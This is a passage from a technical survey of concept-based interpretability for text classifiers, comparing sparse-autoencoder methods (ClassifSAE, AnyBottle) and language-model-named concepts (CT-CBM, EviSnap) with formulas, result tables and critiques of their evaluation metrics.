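where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction. Training minimises the difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$, with no labels. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a BERT model that classifies news articles. It turns each token's 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which only 8 are active for any token. One feature responds to sports statistics.

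The 6,144 features are too many to inspect one by one, so Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that ranks them by their relation to the classifier's predictions and errors. For example, it can list the features whose articles the model most often mislabels as business when they are about technology. Five doctoral students each tried the tool on the news classifier for half an hour. They found the rankings useful, but some features had no clear meaning. Copying a highlighted excerpt into the tool's test box didn't always activate the feature again, because words outside the excerpt had contributed to the token's vector.

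### Adapting the autoencoder to a classifier

Most of a general autoencoder's features are unrelated to the label. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) address this with ClassifSAE, presented in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. They train an autoencoder on the texts of one classification task, using only the vector that summarises each text. They jointly train a small classifier to reproduce the language model's predicted labels from a subset of the features. This concentrates the task-relevant features in that subset, while the remaining features help with reconstruction. They compare methods using 20 concepts for each.

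Le Bail and colleagues also noticed that many features were active in a large share of the texts and correlated with one another. They therefore penalise any feature that is active in more than a tenth of a batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}=\sum_j\sum_{i\notin\mathcal{I}_j}|z_i^{\,j}|,$$

where $\mathcal{I}_j$ is the tenth of the texts with the strongest activations of feature $j$. In a batch of 100 texts, a feature active in 14 incurs a penalty for the four weakest. This term would also discourage CLARITY's pattern, since two concepts that are both active in every positive review exceed the limit by far.

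Three tests evaluate the concepts. The first replaces the internal vector with its reconstruction from the 20 concepts and checks whether the language model still makes the same prediction. The second removes one concept from texts where it is active and measures how often the prediction flips. The third measures interpretability as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of texts that activate a concept, using embeddings from a separate sentence encoder. This score is standardised so that 0 is the average for random pairs from the dataset. The following results are averages over four datasets. HI-Concept is an earlier method that directly rewards concepts for affecting the prediction.

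| Language model | Method | Same prediction (%) | Flips on removal (%) | Similarity | Texts activating a concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Plain autoencoder | 97.4 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 20 |
| BERT | HI-Concept | 99.3 | 29.7 | 0.18 | 39 |
| BERT | ClassifSAE | 97.7 | 9.9 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain autoencoder | 88.9 | 16.0 | 0.07 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HI-Concept | 98.3 | 7.3 | 0.10 | 61 |
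| Llama 3.1 8B | ClassifSAE | 96.4 | 17.6 | 0.37 | 10 |

ClassifSAE has the highest similarity for six of the seven language models tested. With Llama, an earlier method called ConceptSHAP is slightly ahead, at 0.39. But the comparison favours narrow concepts. AG News has four equal categories, so a concept active in 61% of the articles must span at least three of them, and its articles will be fairly dissimilar however clear the concept is. A concept active in 10% can stay within a single category. Comparing each concept with an arbitrary tenth of the articles from one category would show how much of the similarity comes from the category alone. The score also favours topics over other kinds of meaning. A concept for sarcasm would score badly because people are sarcastic about many subjects.

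These explanations describe the language model only approximately. The model's remaining layers process the reconstructed vector after the concept layer, so the output isn't a sum of contributions. With Llama, the reconstruction changed the predicted label for 3.6% of texts. Le Bail and colleagues use a single vector per text, so a concept can be linked to a text but not to particular words. They note that few methods connect concepts to both the input and the output.

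### Adding concepts where the current set fails

AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues' method that adds concepts one at a time, searches a large autoencoder for the few features that a task needs. For text, the main experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with an autoencoder of 64,512 features. A feature's value for a document is its highest activation on any token. The teacher is a small neural network that predicts the label from Gemma's representation of the text.

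Each round begins by predicting the teacher's outputs $Y_T$ as well as possible from a constant and the features chosen so far. The residual $R$ is what this linear fit leaves unexplained. Among the documents with the largest residuals, the method looks for tokens that influenced the teacher but not the current concept model. The features most active on these tokens become candidates, with the score

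$$s_j=\frac{\|c_j^\top R\|_2}{\|c_j\|_2},$$

where $c_j$ lists feature $j$'s values over all documents. Suppose there are four documents with residuals of 1, 1, −1 and −1 for a single class:

| Candidate's values | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.41 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The first candidate scores highest because it is active only where the teacher's output is higher than the current features predict. A feature that is active everywhere scores zero because it would only duplicate the constant term.

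When adding features no longer helps, a final linear layer learns to predict the true labels. Training repeatedly sets all concepts after a random point in the list to zero, so the model can also predict from the first few alone. This lets it stop early on easy documents.

| Dataset | Method | Concepts | Accuracy | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | All active features | 31,477 | 90.4 | 0.33 |
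| AG News | AnyBottle | 94 | 90.4 | 0.47 |
| PubMed-20k | All active features | 25,893 | 73.6 | 0.45 |
| PubMed-20k | AnyBottle | 100 | 76.0 | 0.53 |

PubMed-20k consists of sentences from medical abstracts, which the model classifies as background, objective, methods, results or conclusion. The accuracies are averages over the classes. AnyBottle's accuracy is within 0.2 points of its teacher's on both datasets, while it uses less than half a percent of the active features.

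For the interpretability score, a language model reads the documents that activate a concept most and describes the concept in one sentence. It then reads 20 other documents, half with strong activations and half with weak or none, and predicts from the description how active the concept is in each. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A correlation of 0.47 means a linear fit to the predictions would explain about 22% of the variation, so the descriptions are informative but incomplete. A person who used them as names for the concepts would often be wrong about when a concept applies.

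Stopping early saved only a modest number of concepts for text. On AG News, the model needed about 63 of its 94 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy, and 64 to reach 95%. This may be partly because training cut the list only at powers of two.

A second experiment shows how much AnyBottle depends on the teacher. When Stammer and colleagues used an even smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, as the teacher, AnyBottle selected only 30 concepts on AG News and reached 70.5%. A linear layer on all the active features of the same autoencoder reached 88.3%. AnyBottle's interpretability score was just 0.09, so the concepts in a small set aren't necessarily clear. AnyBottle also can't select a concept that the autoencoder never learned, and if the teacher relies on a shortcut, AnyBottle will look for features that reproduce it.

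### Concepts that a language model writes down

Concepts can also start as phrases proposed by a language model, such as "financial terms", which the classifier then learns to detect. Early versions of this approach depended on large commercial models. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 both to propose concepts and to detect them in every new text. C3M combines concepts labelled by people with others from ChatGPT, and CB-LLM scores each text by its similarity to ChatGPT's concepts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes these concepts for being free-text descriptions without a standard format, and instead uses simple adjectives because language models can judge well whether an adjective fits a text. Feng et al. (2025), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use the language model's proposals as a starting point for a statistical search, which also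 gives a measure of uncertainty.

A list of this kind can easily be too long or too short. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) address this with CT-CBM in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*. A language model with 9 billion parameters first lists the topics of each text. The researchers cluster similar topics, and the model names each cluster from the 15 topics nearest its centre. They start with enough concepts to cover 99% of the training texts and add more in rounds. In each round they train the classifier with and without an extra connection that bypasses the concepts, much like CLARITY's skip connection, but used only to measure what the concepts still lack. They stop adding concepts when the classifier without the connection reaches at least 95% of the performance of the one with it, and then remove the connection permanently.

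With BERT as the original classifier and concept labels that a language model produced by C3M's procedure, the results on three of the five datasets were:

| Dataset | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, CT-CBM | Concepts, CT-CBM and C3M | Detection F1, CT-CBM and C3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.6 | 12 and 41 | 74.5 and 68.8 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 92.7 | 14 and 68 | 84.5 and 68.7 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 15 and 57 | 62.3 and 53.5 |

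Twelve named concepts are few enough for a person to check, and correcting up to four of them per article raised accuracy on AG News from 90.6% to 91.8%. On the medical abstracts, the concept model satisfied the stopping rule and so counted as "complete", but it is six points less accurate than BERT. The rule compares two versions of the new model, so it can't detect a loss of accuracy that both share.

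Detection F1 measures whether the classifier finds a concept where a language model said it was present, so it doesn't show that people would agree. CT-CBM also chooses concepts partly for being easy to detect. Its test marks a concept as present in the half of the texts with the highest scores. If the concept really occurs in a share $p$ of the texts, with $p$ at most one half, the best possible result is

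$$F_1\le\frac{2p}{p+0.5}.$$

A concept that occurs in half the texts can reach 1, but one that occurs in 5% can reach only 0.18, even if every text that contains it ranks above all the others. The selection is therefore biased against rare concepts, which may be the ones that matter for an unusual document.

Named concepts can make a model's mistakes easier to understand. In one news article, replacing "stock" with "man" changed the prediction from business to sport. The active concept changed from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials", so the error began when the model detected the concepts. Bhan and colleagues use a separate attribution method to estimate which words activate each concept, because the concepts don't identify those words.

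### Phrases tied to sentences

*EviSnap* (Dai and El-Roby, 2026) predicts how a person will rate a product in one category, such as music, from that person's reviews in another, such as films. Before training, a language model reads the reviews once and writes 6 to 10 short phrases about what the person likes or dislikes, such as "fast pacing", each with supporting sentences copied word for word. It does the same for each product, using other people's reviews and without marking likes or dislikes.

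The researchers cluster all the phrases into 128 concepts and name each after the phrase nearest its centre. A sentence supports a concept to the extent that their vectors point in the same direction, with negative values set to zero. The model pools these values over a person's sentences, giving the most weight to the strongest match, and subtracts the result for dislikes from the result for likes. A matrix $M$, which training keeps close to the identity, then converts the preferences from one category to the other. With $a_k$ for the converted preference and $b_k$ for how strongly the product shows concept $k$, the predicted rating of product $i$ is

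$$\hat r=\mu+\beta_i+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\underbrace{\big(w_k\,a_kb_k+v_k\,a_k+u_k\,b_k\big)}_{\text{contribution of concept }k}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $\beta_i$ is a constant for the product, and $w_k$, $v_k$ and $u_k$ are learned weights. The sum is exact unless the result falls outside the rating scale and the model clips it.

In one example, the concept "musicianship/deep cuts" adds 0.45 stars to the predicted rating of an album, "great value" adds 0.32 and "nostalgia" adds 0.28. The evidence given for "musicianship/deep cuts" is the user's remark "A MUST FOR EVERY MUSICIAN!" and a sentence about the album's lesser-known performances. Although the contributions sum exactly, these two pieces of evidence are only loosely connected, since someone who recommends a work to musicians may have no interest in rare recordings.

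A concept's contribution can also come from something other than what the person wrote about it. The last term, $u_kb_k$, depends only on the product, so a concept can raise the prediction for someone who never mentioned it. And because of $M$, a converted preference can come mostly from a different concept. If a person's value is 0.1 for concept $k$ and 0.8 for another concept that $M$ carries over with weight 0.4, then $a_k=0.1+0.32=0.42$. About three quarters of that value comes from the other concept, but the explanation cites the sentence that best matches concept $k$. Listing the terms $M_{kj}a_j$ separately would correct this but make the explanation longer.

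Dai and El-Roby tested six transfers between books, films and music on Amazon reviews. EviSnap had the smallest average error in five of them. Its mean over all six was 0.818 stars, compared with 0.838 for HeroGraph, the best competitor by this measure. The exception was the transfer from music to films, where HeroGraph's error was 0.802 and EviSnap's was 0.899. In a separate comparison on this transfer, removing the two terms that depend on only the person or only the product raised EviSnap's error from 0.901 to 0.917, and the product term accounted for most of the increase.

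The EviSnap evaluation also deleted the concepts with the largest contributions and found that the score changed far more than after random deletions. This result was certain in advance, because removing the $m$ largest positive terms from a sum lowers it at least as much as removing any other $m$ terms. Keeping only the largest contributions is more informative, because it shows how many concepts a reader needs to approximate the score. For models without labelled concepts, *CBM-Bench* (2026) similarly recommends plotting task performance as concepts are removed or restored in order of importance. A harder test of EviSnap would be to edit a cited sentence in the original review and run the language model again.

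### What a reader has to inspect

The models differ in what they ask of a reader. ConRAT's main beer model is included for comparison:

| Model | Source of concept names | Text that a concept points to | Concepts | Exact sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAT | People, after training | Its own snippet | 5 | Yes, in the logits |
| CLARITY | None given | One passage for all concepts | 50 to 200 | Only with a linear classifier and no skip connection |
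| ClassifSAE | Interpretation of example texts | None in particular | 20 | No |
| AnyBottle | A language model, after selection | The most active token | 94 to 100 | Yes, in the logits |
| CT-CBM | A language model, before training | None without a separate method | 12 to 19 | Yes, in the logits |
| EviSnap | The phrase nearest the cluster centre | Copied sentences | 128 | Yes, before clipping |

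It is easier to check whether a model detects a concept correctly when the concept is named before training. We can check whether CT-CBM detected "financial terms" correctly, but a description of an AnyBottle concept may be wrong only because the describer misunderstood the concept. ProtoLens, which describes each prototype with three training sentences, has the same problem. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many methods rely on fixed concept lists or place a single concept layer near the output. An exact sum at that layer doesn't explain how the language model computed the concept values.

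Of these models, EviSnap comes closest to ConRAT's guarantee. It encodes each copied sentence separately, so words outside those sentences can't affect a concept's value, although copied sentences that the explanation doesn't display still can. Like ConRAT's generator, the language model that picks the sentences reads everything and chooses what the rest of the system receives. But Dai and El-Roby never train it on the rating error, so it isn't rewarded for developing a code like the one with the bottle and the glass.
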